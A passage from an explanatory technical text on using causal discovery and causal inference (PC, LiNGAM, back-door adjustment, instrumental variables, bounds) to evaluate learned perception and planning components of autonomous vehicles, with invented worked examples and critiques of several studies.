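But a simulated experiment measures effects on simulated images. A renderer may whiten distant objects by a formula, while real fog also scatters the headlights and leaves droplets on the lens. A detector may also respond to rendered skin or asphalt in ways unrelated to the weather. The size of this gap depends on the renderer and the network, so engineers have to measure it for their own component. They could, for instance, compare real and rendered images of pedestrians at 30 metres in daylight. If the detector misses 1% of the real pedestrians and 3% of the rendered ones, engineers should not copy the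 simulated rates into a contract. Even close agreement would leave doubt about the simulator's accuracy in dense fog or heavy snow, where real images are scarce and engineers rely on it most. Giamattei and colleagues inspected their simulated scenarios and found none that were physically impossible, but that is a much weaker test than comparing simulated images with real ones.

### A run of the PC algorithm

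PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a constraint-based method. It tests which variables are independent of each other and keeps only the graphs consistent with the results.

In an invented example, a log records four yes-or-no variables: whether it is night, whether it rains, whether the pedestrian has low contrast in the image, and whether the detector misses the pedestrian. PC is given the log but not the process that generated it, which is as follows. Half of the images are taken at night, and it rains in 30% of both day and night images. Contrast is low in 10% of dry daytime images, 40% of rainy daytime images, 50% of dry night images and 80% of rainy night images. The detector misses 12% of low-contrast pedestrians and 2% of the others, whatever the time or weather. The log is large enough to ignore sampling error.

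PC begins by drawing a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines. It then compares the variables two at a time.

| Comparison | Rates | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, by day and at night | 30%, 30% | Deleted |
| Low contrast, by day and at night | 19%, 59% | Kept |
| Low contrast, when dry and in rain | 30%, 60% | Kept |
| Misses, by day and at night | 3.9%, 7.9% | Kept for now |
| Misses, when dry and in rain | 5%, 8% | Kept for now |
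| Misses, with good and low contrast | 2%, 12% | Kept |

In the next round, PC repeats the tests while holding a third variable fixed. The detector misses 12% in low-contrast images and 2% in other images, both by day and at night. Once we know the contrast, knowing whether it is night doesn't help predict misses, so PC deletes the line between night and misses. It deletes the line between rain and misses for the same reason. Three lines remain, connecting contrast to each of the other variables, and no further test removes them.

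PC next orients the edges. Night and rain are both connected to contrast but not to each other, and PC separated them without holding contrast fixed. This fits only if the arrows run from both night and rain into contrast. If contrast were a cause of either or both, night and rain would be related in the log. The pattern also shows among low-contrast images, where it rains in 63% of the daytime ones but only 41% of the night ones, because low contrast in a daytime image usually has a cause other than darkness, such as rain.

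Only the line between contrast and misses still needs a direction. If the arrow ran from misses to contrast, night and misses would both point into contrast, the same pattern as before. But night and misses became independent only when PC held contrast fixed, which rules this out. The arrow must therefore run from contrast to misses, and with it PC has recovered the whole graph.

This example happened to suit PC. If rain had been more common at night, PC would have kept the line between night and rain and could not have put an arrowhead on any of the four remaining lines. Different graphs can imply the same independences, in which case the log alone is not enough to distinguish them.

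#### What PC takes for granted

Giamattei and colleagues list three main assumptions behind discovery algorithms of this kind. The causal Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of everything it does not affect, once we know its direct causes. Causal sufficiency requires the log to contain every common cause of any two recorded variables. Faithfulness requires that variables look independent only if the graph implies that they are, not because two effects happen to cancel.

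Cancellation is a serious worry in driving because engineers design controllers to cancel disturbances. In the earlier braking example, the planner slowed to 15 metres per second in rain, which was not quite enough to make up for the wet road. If it had slowed to 14.1 metres per second, the car would have stopped in about 25.5 metres, the same distance as in dry weather. A correlation test would then find no relation between rain and stopping distance, although rain affects the distance through both friction and speed.

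Small samples cause a similar problem, because when PC fails to detect a dependence, it treats the variables as independent. To detect the difference between miss rates of 5% and 8% four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, we need about 1,050 independent images in each kind of weather. For a better detector, with miss rates of 0.5% and 0.8%, we need more than 11,000. Consecutive video frames are so alike that a minute of video provides far fewer independent images than it has frames.

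Missing one relation can also make PC point other arrows the wrong way. Suppose PC fails to detect that rain and misses are related, and deletes the line between them in the first round. Rain and misses are then both connected to contrast but not to each other, and PC separated them without holding contrast fixed, so by the rule above it draws an arrow from misses to contrast. This error is easy to spot, because a missed detection cannot change an image that the camera has already taken, and most software lets users forbid such arrows in advance. Errors between two weather or traffic variables are harder to spot.

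### Scores, noise and time

Score-based methods compare whole graphs instead of testing one pair of variables at a time. A common score is

$$\log L - \frac{k}{2}\log n,$$

where $L$ is the probability that the fitted graph gives to the data, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. The second term is a penalty on complicated graphs. In the detector example, an arrow from rain to misses would add two parameters, so with 10,000 images it would have to raise $\log L$ by more than 9.2 to pay for itself. Four variables allow 543 different graphs without cycles, and ten variables allow more than $4 \times 10^{18}$. Algorithms such as GES therefore don't try them all. GES starts without arrows, adds the ones that improve the score most, and then removes any that no longer help. It needs a score that suits the data, and it usually cannot separate graphs that imply the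 same independences.

Noise-based methods can sometimes find the direction of an arrow from only two variables. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise that is not normally distributed. For example, let $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Y = X + E$, where $E$ has the same distribution and is independent of $X$. In the true direction, subtracting $X$ from $Y$ leaves $E$, which is independent of $X$. In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction of $X$ is $Y/2$. The remainder is 0 when $Y$ is 2 or $-2$, but $+1$ or $-1$ when $Y$ is 0, so it depends on $Y$. LiNGAM requires continuous noise but uses the same asymmetry. If $X$ and $E$ were both normal, the remainder would be independent in both directions, and this method could not tell them apart. Additive noise models extend the idea to curved relationships, where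 they also work with normal noise apart from some special cases. They fail if noise enters in another way, for example by multiplying the effect.

Time-series methods use the fact that causes come before their effects. This suits the driving loop, which becomes a graph without cycles once each moment has its own variables. PCMCI, first developed for climate data, uses tests like those of PC to shortlist earlier values that might affect each variable. It then tests every candidate link while holding fixed the shortlisted causes of both variables. This second step reduces false alarms from quantities such as speed, which change slowly and so resemble their own recent past. PCMCI assumes that the log includes all common causes and that the links stay the same throughout the recording.

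That last assumption often fails in traffic. For example, a driver reacts to the car ahead only when it is close. In an earlier benchmark on two real driving datasets and a synthetic one, Howard and Kunze found that time-series methods struggled for this reason and because drivers rarely influenced each other in the short recordings available.

### Learned graphs as a guide for testing

Some of the most developed uses of causal discovery in driving are in software testing, where an imperfect graph can still be useful if it helps find failures sooner. CART, the method of Giamattei and colleagues, learns a graph and equations from simulated tests it has already run. It then picks one input of a promising test and uses the model to predict what would happen under each possible value of that input, typically with an intervention such as $\mathrm{do}(\text{target speed} = 40\text{ km/h})$. CART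 runs only the version it predicts to be most dangerous in the simulator, adds the result to its data and learns the model again. It took 7.25 seconds on average to produce a new test and nine minutes to run it.

The experiments used the CARLA simulator and Pylot, a modular driving system with pre-trained neural networks. Each test had 16 inputs, including road type, weather, target speed and the presence of other vehicles. Six requirements covered collisions, lane keeping, traffic rules and reaching the destination. After learning from 50 random tests, models from five discovery algorithms predicted a combined danger score for 50 unseen tests with an error of 5 to 6%. SAMOTA, a rival method that predicts with ordinary machine learning, had an error of about 15%, though it was slightly better at ranking the tests by danger.

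The team then ran each method 20 times, giving it two hours per run to find failures. Starting from 39 earlier tests, CART typically found violations of two of the six requirements, no more than the other methods. It typically found violations of three when it started from 100. When the aim was to find as many violations as possible, CART with 100 initial tests found 13.65 per run, compared with 8.8 for SAMOTA, also starting from 100, and 5.25 for random testing. No method produced a violation of the pedestrian-distance requirement, so we learn little from the study about how Pylot fails around pedestrians.

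Predicting unseen tests is a better check than fitting old ones, but it only checks the predictions. The learned graphs could not be checked directly because nobody knew the true graph. The five algorithms also predicted about equally well, so if their graphs differed, accuracy could not show which was right. Giamattei and colleagues found that 150 initial tests gave the same graph as 100, and concluded that 100 were enough to closely approximate the true model. The match suggests that random error had little effect on the graph, but a method with a wrong assumption can also return the same wrong graph every time.

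The arrow in their graph from road type to the vehicle's target speed, which they use as an example of confounding that causal inference can remove, looks doubtful. The test generator sets both inputs, and the random tests drew every input uniformly. Unless the simulator ties target speed to the road, the arrow probably reflects chance or how CART selected its later tests. If the inputs are independent, there is no confounding between them and the outputs, and an ordinary statistical model could estimate the same effects. CART's advantage may then come more from the kind of equations it fits than from causality.

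The graph also describes the whole vehicle. In one example, Giamattei and colleagues list ten tests that ended too close to another vehicle, nine of which included a bicycle, motorcycle or other two-wheeler. They suggest that the obstacle detector may be poor at recognising two-wheelers. This is plausible, but the planner or the brakes could produce the same pattern. An engineer would have to add the detector's output to the variables or test the detector separately to find out whether it is at fault.

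#### A new graph for every scenario

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng et al., 2025) uses causal discovery to find more varied failures. Its method, Causal-Fuzzer, divides the area around the tested vehicle into 32 zones, covering eight directions at four distances. One variable per zone records whether the zone contains another vehicle. Five more record whether the tested vehicle accelerates, slows, turns left, turns right or keeps going, and two record whether either side has caused a collision. Causal-Fuzzer applies LiNGAM to the successive moments of one simulated scenario to obtain a graph of these 39 variables. It prioritises scenarios whose graphs contain new combinations of arrows, and it more often alters the routes and speeds of vehicles that appear to have a strong effect.

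The team tested version 7.0 of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, on two straight-road tasks and two junction tasks in the LGSVL simulator. In ten-hour runs, Causal-Fuzzer found 98.4 violations on average, compared with 42.4 for the best of three other methods. It needed 32.1 scenarios to find its first failure, while the best of the others needed 71.5. When Tang and colleagues replaced the causal choice of vehicles with a random one, the number of violations fell to 52.6. The graphs seem to help the search, although the team ran each method only twice per task.

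They also report that Causal-Fuzzer found nearly twice as many kinds of violation as the next best method, 12.9 against 6.8. But they define a kind of violation by the arrows in the learned graphs, so this result depends on how accurate those graphs are. The raw count of violations doesn't have this problem.

There are good reasons to doubt that the graphs are literally correct. All 39 variables are either 0 or 1, while LiNGAM assumes weighted sums and continuous noise. Tang and colleagues checked each of 200 graphs against data from the same scenario that had produced it. One test compares a graph with copies in which the variables have been shuffled, but a graph can score better than those copies and still contain many wrong arrows. In another test, they added a random common cause to the data and found that the estimated effects barely changed. Random numbers unrelated to the scenario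 would almost never change the estimates much, so this test cannot reveal a real confounder that is missing from the data.

Causal-Fuzzer also learned a new graph for each scenario, although Apollo's software did not change. Each graph therefore summarises at best the relations that appeared in one drive, and it mixes perception, planning, control and the behaviour of nearby traffic. To predict a component's miss rate in a new setting, an engineer needs a model that holds across many scenarios.

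### Discovering who reacted to whom

Howard and Kunze tried causal discovery on 3,396 scenes from highD, a dataset of real driving on German motorways. Each scene contained two cars in convoy and a third vehicle in another lane. The expected graph has a single arrow, from the lead car to the one behind it.

Their method replaces experiments on the road with simulated counterfactuals. It first extracts decisions from the recorded speeds. For example, if a car accelerates or brakes for at least a second and its speed changes by at least one metre per second, the method treats this as a decision to reach a new speed. It then takes a decision $C$ by one driver and a later decision $E$ by another, and simulates the scene four times: with both decisions, without $E$, without $C$, and without either.

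Suppose that $C$ is the lead driver's braking and $E$ is the following driver's braking. The cars collide if only the lead driver brakes, but not if both brake or neither does. The following driver had to brake because the lead driver did, so the method draws an arrow between the two decisions. It also draws one if $E$ is instead an action that would have led to a collision without $C$, such as speeding up into a gap that the car ahead has just opened. It draws no arrow if the following car would have crashed without $E$ whatever the lead driver did, because the following driver had a reason to act anyway.

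Howard and Kunze measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of real links that the method finds. The collision-based method scored 0.649, about 0.2 more than the best of the time-series methods. Guessing each link by coin toss would score around 0.25, since only one of the six possible links is real and the toss would find it half the time. If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.649 still means that about a third of the reported links are wrong and the method misses about a third of the real ones.

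A more elaborate version used a reward based on speed, time to collision and actual collisions. It reached only 0.514, and adding it to the collision test did not help. Howard and Kunze conclude that the reward needs more tuning, and suggest learning it from data instead of guessing what drivers want.

This study did compare its graphs with an answer fixed in advance, but that answer came from how the researchers selected the scenes. They chose convoys whose speeds changed enough to suggest a reaction, and took the third vehicle from a separate lane so that it would be independent. In a real scene, both convoy drivers may have reacted to a traffic jam further ahead, or one may have been watching the next lane. The simulation also assumes that drivers pursue target speeds and avoid collisions. The results show that the method is useful for analysing motorway traffic, but the graphs describe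 human drivers, not how a neural network turns an image into a detection.

### Experts draw the graph and data fill in the numbers

Given these difficulties, many researchers have people draw the graph and use data only for the mechanisms, as Gansch and colleagues did in the luminance example. Once the graph is drawn, engineers can fill in a probability table mostly by counting. If the log contains 2,000 low-contrast pedestrians and the detector missed 240 of them, the entry is 12%. But tables grow quickly. A variable with five direct causes, each with three levels, needs 243 rows, and some of these combinations may never occur in the log. Engineers can then collect simulated data for the empty rows, or replace the table with an equation that has fewer parameters but may have the wrong functional form.

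Data can also expose mistakes in a drawn graph. In the friction study by Koopmann and colleagues, analysts first check whether their proposed causes, such as weather and tyres, adequately account for how often low friction occurs. They then check whether low friction accounts for the rise in danger, which they measure by how much of the car's braking or steering ability a manoeuvre requires. If the estimated effect is small, they drop the factor. Koopmann and colleagues also use the Markov condition as a sign of whether a list of direct causes is complete. In the braking example, once we know the friction and the speed, knowing whether it is raining should not help us predict the stopping distance. If it does help, the graph lacks an arrow or a variable.

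Physics can supply both the causal graph and the equations for the moving parts of a driving system. Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, argue for designing causal models from established knowledge of motion, control and planning instead of discovering them. For example, a car's speed now is its speed one time step ago plus its acceleration multiplied by the length of the step. Ordinary temporal models need a separate copy of every variable for each time step, so a long scene produces a huge graph. Howard and Kunze instead use a special variable that looks up the value from the previous step, which keeps the graph the same size however long the scene lasts. This is a good way to model the parts of the vehicle that are not learned. A trained pedestrian detector has no established equation, so its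 part of the model still has to come from data.

#### The cost of drawing the wrong arrows

Drenkow and colleagues provide the most direct test of expert graphs with learned numbers, in a study of vision networks outside driving. Their method starts from a graph of the factors that shape an image, such as lighting, exposure and sensor noise. The aim is to find how much a network's accuracy would change if a factor $V$ went from $v$ to $v'$ while the other factors responded as usual. The estimate is

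$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat\mu(w_i, v') - \hat\mu(w_i, v)\big],$$

where $w_i$ contains the values of the confounders for image $i$, and $\hat\mu$ is a statistical model that predicts whether the network will be right. This is the calculation from the luminance example, in which weather kept its usual proportions, with a flexible model in place of the table.

To have known effects to check against, the team generated ten random graphs, each with five kinds of image damage such as blur, noise and low contrast, and applied the damage to 50,000 photographs per graph. In one set of images, the kinds of damage influenced each other as the graph specified. In the others, the team set one kind of damage directly, regardless of the rest. They estimated the effects from the first set alone and compared the estimates with the effects measured in the other sets. For three image classifiers,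 the estimates were off by an average of 0.76 to 0.91 percentage points, while a typical effect was a loss of about 5 points.

The effects depended heavily on what other damage the image had. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reduced one classifier's accuracy by 29.1 points on its own, but by only 7 and 12.4 points in two worlds with other damage. A developer who tests each kind of damage separately could therefore misjudge which one matters most on the road. Networks with similar average scores can also respond differently to the same change. In rendered scenes of simple objects, two networks had average scores of 57.8 and 57.5, but the estimated effect of a change in lighting was 12.7 points for one and 3.1 for the other.

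Drenkow and colleagues then gave their method incorrect graphs. Adding up to four false arrows increased the average error by no more than 0.04 points, while removing up to four true ones increased it by about 0.4. An unnecessary arrow usually only adds a variable to adjust for, but a missing arrow can leave a confounder unadjusted. For factors like these, experts who are unsure about an arrow should probably include it, provided they have enough data to estimate the larger model.

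The graph may matter more than these results suggest. Random graphs of this kind have only about five arrows on average, so removing four leaves very little. If the estimates were still nearly right, confounding in these worlds was probably weak. A wrong graph may cause larger errors on a road where snow, darkness and slow traffic occur together. The averages also hide larger errors for some factors. The team altered only the arrows, and the data always included every kind of damage in the images, whereas a real driving log might lack a factor such as dirt on the lens.

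## Graphs, effects and counterfactuals that data cannot determine

Even if engineers had an unlimited driving log and knew exactly how often every combination of recorded conditions and detector outputs occurs, they could not answer some questions about the causal model from it. We have already seen this for variables learned from images. It is also true when the variables are agreed, such as fog, distance and misses. The log can still leave open which way an arrow points, how large an effect is, and what would have happened on a particular occasion.

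### Arrows that fit the log in both directions

Dense traffic slows cars down, but slow cars also bunch up into dense traffic. Suppose traffic is dense in 40% of a log's scenes, and slow in 60% of the dense scenes and 10% of the others. Traffic is then slow in 30% of all scenes. By Bayes' rule, it is dense in 80% of the slow scenes and about 23% of the rest. A model with an arrow from density to speed and a model with the arrow reversed can both reproduce all these numbers.

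The two models make different predictions about a new speed limit that makes all traffic slow. Traffic stays dense in 40% of scenes if density affects speed, but the share rises to 80% if speed affects density. Dense traffic hides pedestrians from the camera, so the effect of the speed limit on missed detections depends on which variable affects the other, and we can't determine that from the log.

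Graphs are Markov equivalent if each can reproduce every probability distribution that the other can. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and arrows from two unconnected variables meet at the same variables. Suppose the log also records short gaps between vehicles, which are related to density only through speed. The arrows could run from density to speed to gaps, from gaps to speed to density, or from speed to both of the others. These three graphs are equivalent. If the arrows from density and gaps met at speed, however, density and gaps would be unrelated, so that graph does not fit the log.

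Time order can direct some of the remaining lines. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) studies variables sorted into tiers, where no arrow may run from a later tier to an earlier one. This rule directs every line between tiers and sometimes lines within a tier. Suppose the log records whether a nearby stadium has a match, and the match is related to traffic speed only through density. The organisers scheduled the match before the traffic formed, so the arrow runs from match to density. The arrow between density and speed must then point to speed, because if it pointed to density, the match and speed would be unrelated. In one of the paper's examples, the independences alone direct two of seven lines, the tiers direct two more, and reasoning like that in the stadium example directs another two.

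Much of this order is already known for a learned component. The scene exists before the camera records it, the image comes before the first layer's activations, each layer comes before the next, and the output comes before the braking. In the earlier log of night, rain, contrast and misses, PC could not direct any of its four lines if rain was more common at night. Sorting the variables into scene, image and output tiers directs three of them. The line between night and rain stays undirected because both are in the scene tier, even though we know that rain does not cause night.

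These gains depend on the tiers being right. Timestamps can give the wrong order, for instance if a weather service reports rain ten minutes after drivers have switched on their wipers. Tiers can also only forbid arrows, not show that one exists. An experiment may help orient lines within a tier. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) treats each intervention as an extra variable with an arrow into its target and applies much the same test. In the traffic example, an engineer could slow all the cars in a simulator that reproduces how traffic forms and see whether density changes.

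### Common causes missing from the log

Night and rain may also be related because the season affects both. Time order does not rule out hidden common causes, and sometimes it suggests one. Verma and Pearl describe a case in which every simple graph that fits the data has an arrow from a later variable to an earlier one. An unrecorded common cause would resolve the contradiction. But allowing hidden variables means that more structures fit the same data. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (2024) points out that if two structures can produce exactly the same distributions of the recorded variables, passive observation can't reveal which one generated the log.

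When the log does contain the common causes, Pearl's back-door formula removes their influence:

$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z).$$

Here $x$ is the condition that we set, $y$ is the outcome, and $z$ runs over the values of a set of variables $Z$. The luminance example used this formula with weather as $Z$. It gives the correct effect under three conditions:

- $X$ does not affect any variable in $Z$;
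- $Z$ blocks every back-door path, which is a path between $X$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X$;
- the value $x$ occurs in every group $z$ that occurs at all.

A variable in $Z$ blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into it. A variable with two such arrows blocks the path unless $Z$ contains that variable or something it affects.

Adjusting for more variables is not always better. In the log of night, rain, contrast and misses, darkness raises the miss rate from 3.9% to 7.9% by lowering contrast. An engineer who adjusts for contrast would find no effect of darkness, because darkness affects misses only through contrast. Selecting data can cause a different error. If a fleet uploads only the moments around hard braking, and both fog and missed detections lead to hard braking, then fog and misses will be related in the uploaded data even if fog never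 causes a miss.

If nobody recorded a common cause, engineers can start recording it, assign the condition at random, or use an instrumental variable. Suppose a manufacturer randomly gives half its cars a firmware version that lengthens the camera's exposure by 2 milliseconds, and the rate of missed pedestrians is 0.6 percentage points higher in these cars than in the rest. If the miss rate rises linearly with exposure, each extra millisecond adds 0.3 points, even if hidden factors affect both exposure and misses. For this estimate to be valid, the firmware must change the exposure, share no cause with the misses, and affect misses only through exposure. If the firmware also compresses the images more heavily, the estimate is wrong.

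#### An instrument tested in a driving simulator

Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, used this method to test whether a newer version of the CARLA simulator needed more computing time per second of simulated driving. The numbers of pedestrians and other vehicles affect both simulated time and computing time, but CARLA does not log them by default. The team used route length as an instrument. They divided its effect on computing time by its effect on simulated time to get the computing time per simulated second.

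To check the answers, Foster and colleagues modified one of the two driving systems to record the missing numbers and worked out the numbers for the other from its code. They then adjusted for traffic in the usual way. For one trained driver, this gave 4.52 seconds of computing per simulated second in the old version and 6.68 in the new one. Estimates using the instrument were 4.47 and 6.83. Over all the drivers and versions, they report a median error of 0.31 seconds for the instrument and only 0.001 for estimates without adjustment.

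The hidden variables therefore caused almost no confounding here, and the study can't show how well an instrument removes a large bias. One of the driving systems always used 120 vehicles and at most one pedestrian, so traffic hardly varied. Using the instrument also changed one of the four verdicts, indicating a slowdown for a driver that had narrowly passed the test after ordinary adjustment. Foster and colleagues point out that a tester who can't observe the confounders can't know which estimate is closer to the truth. The test concerned the simulator's speed, not the quality of the driving, so it's only indirect evidence about learned components.

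Another of their tests shows that a correct graph is not enough for a correct estimate. They checked whether CARLA applied the right penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Hitting a vehicle should have multiplied one driver's score by 0.60, but a simple regression gave an estimate of 0.48. Time spent outside the lane also lowers the score and changes how strongly route completion affects it. With this interaction included, the estimate was 0.60.

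#### Replacing an unrecorded confounder with clusters

Confounding also affects training. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that developed Causal-Fuzzer) gives the example of training data in which other cars brake mostly at junctions. A planner might learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and react slowly to a car braking elsewhere. The method aims to apply the back-door formula during training, but no dataset lists the driving contexts that should serve as $Z$. The team therefore runs an existing driving network over the training data and groups its internal vectors into ten clusters for objects, three for map elements and six for the movements of road users. New modules in the network use these clusters to estimate the context's contribution to a feature and subtract it.

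On recorded drives, the average distance between the planned and the human path fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. But the supplement to *CausalVAD* describes the method as a tractable approximation of back-door adjustment, not a rigorous proof of causal identifiability. The method assumes the context adds a separate term to each feature, so that subtraction can remove it. It also assumes averaging scores before converting them to probabilities gives about the same result as averaging the probabilities.

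The back-door formula weights each context by how common it is overall, but the module that corrects object labels weights the clusters by how closely they resemble the current object. This looks more like the weighting for observed luminance than for luminance set by an engineer. Also, if the original network's vectors don't encode a common cause, the clusters can't represent it. Although the results are good evidence that the modules improve the planner, they are weak support for the claim that it now responds only to real causes.

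### Conditions that never occur together

The requirement that $x$ occurs in every group $z$ is called positivity. Safety rules often violate it on purpose. Suppose a car drives 70% of the time in the city and 30% on unlit country roads, but its rules forbid country roads in dense fog. In the city, the detector misses 8% of pedestrians in dense fog. If fog covered every road, the overall miss rate would be

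$$0.7 \times 8\% + 0.3 \times m,$$

where $m$ is the miss rate on foggy country roads. The log contains no such drives, so $m$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the result anything from 5.6% to 35.6%.

A statistical model will still produce a single number by extrapolating. Suppose that in clear weather the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in the city and 4% on country roads. If fog adds 6 percentage points everywhere, $m$ is 10% and the overall rate is 8.6%. If fog quadruples the miss rate everywhere, $m$ is 16% and the overall rate is 10.4%. Both models fit the log perfectly, and their estimates differ only because they assume different effects of fog.

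Engineers can fill the gap with data from a simulator or test track. They can also limit the claim to the city, where 8% is the right figure if road type is the only confounder. The rules already keep the car off foggy country roads, so this narrower claim fails only when someone changes the rules or the car doesn't follow them.

Combinations that are rare rather than absent make the estimate imprecise. In the luminance example by Gansch and colleagues, bright objects in snow make up just 1% of the log, but the estimate for $\mathrm{do}(\text{high})$ relies on them for snow's full weight of 10%. Foster and colleagues had a similar problem with collisions. Their two most capable drivers, which received the exact positions of everyone on the road, never hit a pedestrian, so the team could not use them to test the penalty for hitting one. Another driver hit only one pedestrian, too few for a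 confidence interval.

### Relations without noise inside a network

PC's faithfulness assumption excludes coincidental independences. Verma and Pearl acknowledge that one can always choose a causal model's parameters to create such an independence. They cite the common defence that, under reasonable conditions, these coincidences have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce one.

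This defence is of little use inside a trained network. The same image normally gives the same activations, so the probabilities that relate one layer to the next are all exactly 0 or 1. A random draw would almost never produce those values either.

One extra variable in the detector example is enough to make PC return the wrong graph. Suppose an activation is on in exactly those images where the pedestrian has low contrast, and the detector uses it. As before, the detector misses 12% of low-contrast pedestrians and 2% of the others. The true graph runs from contrast to the activation to misses. PC tests whether the activation is related to misses among images with the same contrast. The activation never varies in those images, so PC finds no relation and deletes the line between the activation and misses. It then deletes the line between contrast and misses, because contrast never varies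 among images with the same activation. The resulting graph connects neither variable to misses, although both predict them strongly.

More images would not help distinguish contrast from the activation, so an engineer could merge them into one variable. But the engineer has little reason to run causal discovery inside the network, because the network's design already shows which layers feed into which. To learn how much an activation matters, the engineer can intervene on it directly.

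The relation between scene conditions and the output is usually noisy, because fog and distance don't capture thousands of details of the image. This makes PC less likely to fail in this way. But an omitted detail that affects the output, such as wet asphalt, can act as a hidden confounder if it also depends on the weather or traffic.

### The car changes its own inputs

Feedback makes graphs, effects and counterfactuals harder to determine. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car brakes later and gets closer, and the distance may affect whether the detector misses the pedestrian again. Using separate variables for each moment keeps the graph free of cycles, as in the time-series methods, but hidden causes can still act through the feedback loop.

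Suppose half of all pedestrians wear dark clothing, but the log does not record clothing. The detector misses pedestrians in dark clothing in 20% of images and other pedestrians in 2%, regardless of distance. If it misses a pedestrian in the first image, the car is close to the pedestrian in the second. If it finds the pedestrian in the first image, the car brakes and is still far away in the second.

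Of the pedestrians who are close in the second image, 91% wear dark clothing, because most of them are pedestrians the detector missed before. The detector misses 18.4% of the close pedestrians and 10.1% of the distant ones. Distance has no effect on the miss rate in this example, even though the rate in the log is nearly twice as high for close pedestrians. If the car had ignored the detector, the rate would have been 11% at both distances. A new planner that brakes differently would also change the two observed rates, even if the detector stayed the same.

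Using the back-door formula to adjust for whether the detector missed the pedestrian in the first image would block the path from distance through the first miss and clothing to the second miss. However, positivity fails because every pedestrian missed in the first image is close in the second. The adjustment would work if the braking varied for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. Engineers can introduce such variation at random in a simulator, or take the detector out of the loop and show it the same pedestrians at every distance.

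Feedback can also hide what a driving network has learned. Tang and colleagues explain in *CausalVAD* that a network trained to imitate human drivers may learn to predict the driver's next action from the car's recent motion. This works well on recorded drives, where a human was always driving. When the network itself drives, its small deviations become part of the history it uses to compute its next action, and the errors can grow.

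To test for this shortcut, they altered the networks' speed input. With the speed set to zero, the average error of their new planner rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres, and that of the original network from 0.74 to 6.94. The new planner's error was still smaller, but both errors became about nine times as large. With a false speed of 100 metres per second, the new planner's advantage was clearer: its error was 6.01 metres, against 18.31 for the original. A large error doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut, because a car's current speed does help determine where it can be in three seconds. In a simulator where the networks drove the car themselves, the new planner's success rate was 19.4%, compared with 14.2% for the original. This gain is much less impressive than the 75% reduction in collisions on recorded drives.

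### The range that remains without assumptions

When an engineer can't justify any of the remedies, the log still restricts an effect to a range. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give bounds of this kind, and the ones for a single effect are easy to derive. Let $x$ stand for fog, $x'$ for no fog and $y$ for a miss, and let $Y_x$ be the result that the detector would give if we set the weather to fog. We divide the frames into those that were foggy anyway and those that were not:

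$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = P(Y_x = y,\ x) + P(Y_x = y,\ x').$$

In the foggy frames, setting the weather to fog changes nothing, so the first term is just $P(x, y)$, which the log contains. The second term concerns clear frames, and the log does not show what fog would have done to them. It could have caused a miss in none of them or in all of them, so the term lies between 0 and $1 - P(x)$. Therefore

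$$P(x, y) \;\le\; P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) \;\le\; P(x, y) + 1 - P(x).$$

Suppose 10% of frames are foggy, and 1% of all frames are foggy and contain a miss, so the observed miss rate in fog is 10%. The bounds on the causal effect run from 0.01 to 0.91. Their width, 0.90, equals the share of clear frames, and collecting more frames does not narrow it.

The range for clear weather is narrower, because most frames are already clear. If 1.8% of all frames are clear and contain a miss, the miss rate under $\mathrm{do}(x')$ lies between 0.018 and 0.118. The difference between the two effects can then be anything from $-0.108$ to $0.892$. Its range always has width 1 and includes zero, so without assumptions even an unlimited log is not enough to determine whether fog helps or harms the detector.

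Assumptions narrow these ranges. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that fog never turns a miss into a detection. Under this assumption, the miss rate in clear weather lies between 0.018 and 0.028, but the range for fog shrinks only slightly, to between 0.028 and 0.91. An engineer might instead assume that fog would cause misses in at most 30% of the clear frames, three times the observed rate in foggy frames. The upper limit for fog then falls to $0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.28$. Because the assumption is explicit, a critic can dispute the 30% and see how the result changes. A later section explains how such ranges enter a safety bound.

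### Counterfactuals after a perfect experiment

Randomly assigning fog would determine its average effect on how often a detector misses pedestrians, but not whether fog caused a particular miss. To see why, suppose a tester flips a fair coin to decide whether to add fog. Let $X = 1$ if the tester adds fog and 0 otherwise, and let $U$ be a hidden feature of the scene that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. $Y = 1$ means that the detector misses the pedestrian. In model A, $Y = U$, so fog has no effect. In model B, $Y$ is $X$ xor $U$, which is 1 if exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1.

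| Hidden feature $U$ | A: without fog | A: with fog | B: without fog | B: with fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| 1 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |

In both models the detector misses half the pedestrians with fog and half without it. Setting $Y$ doesn't distinguish the models either, since $X$ remains a fair coin flip in both. So no experiment on $X$ and $Y$, however large, can tell them apart. But the models disagree about what would have happened without the fog in any frame with fog and a miss. The detector would still have missed the pedestrian in model A, but would have found the pedestrian in model B. The models disagree in the same way about every other frame.

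Faithfulness would favour model A, because in model B fog affects misses even though the two look independent. But the experiment gives no evidence for choosing A over B, and an investigator could reach the wrong conclusion about every miss.

#### How often fog was necessary

Tian and Pearl call the quantity at issue the probability of necessity, or PN. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred:

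$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid x, y),$$

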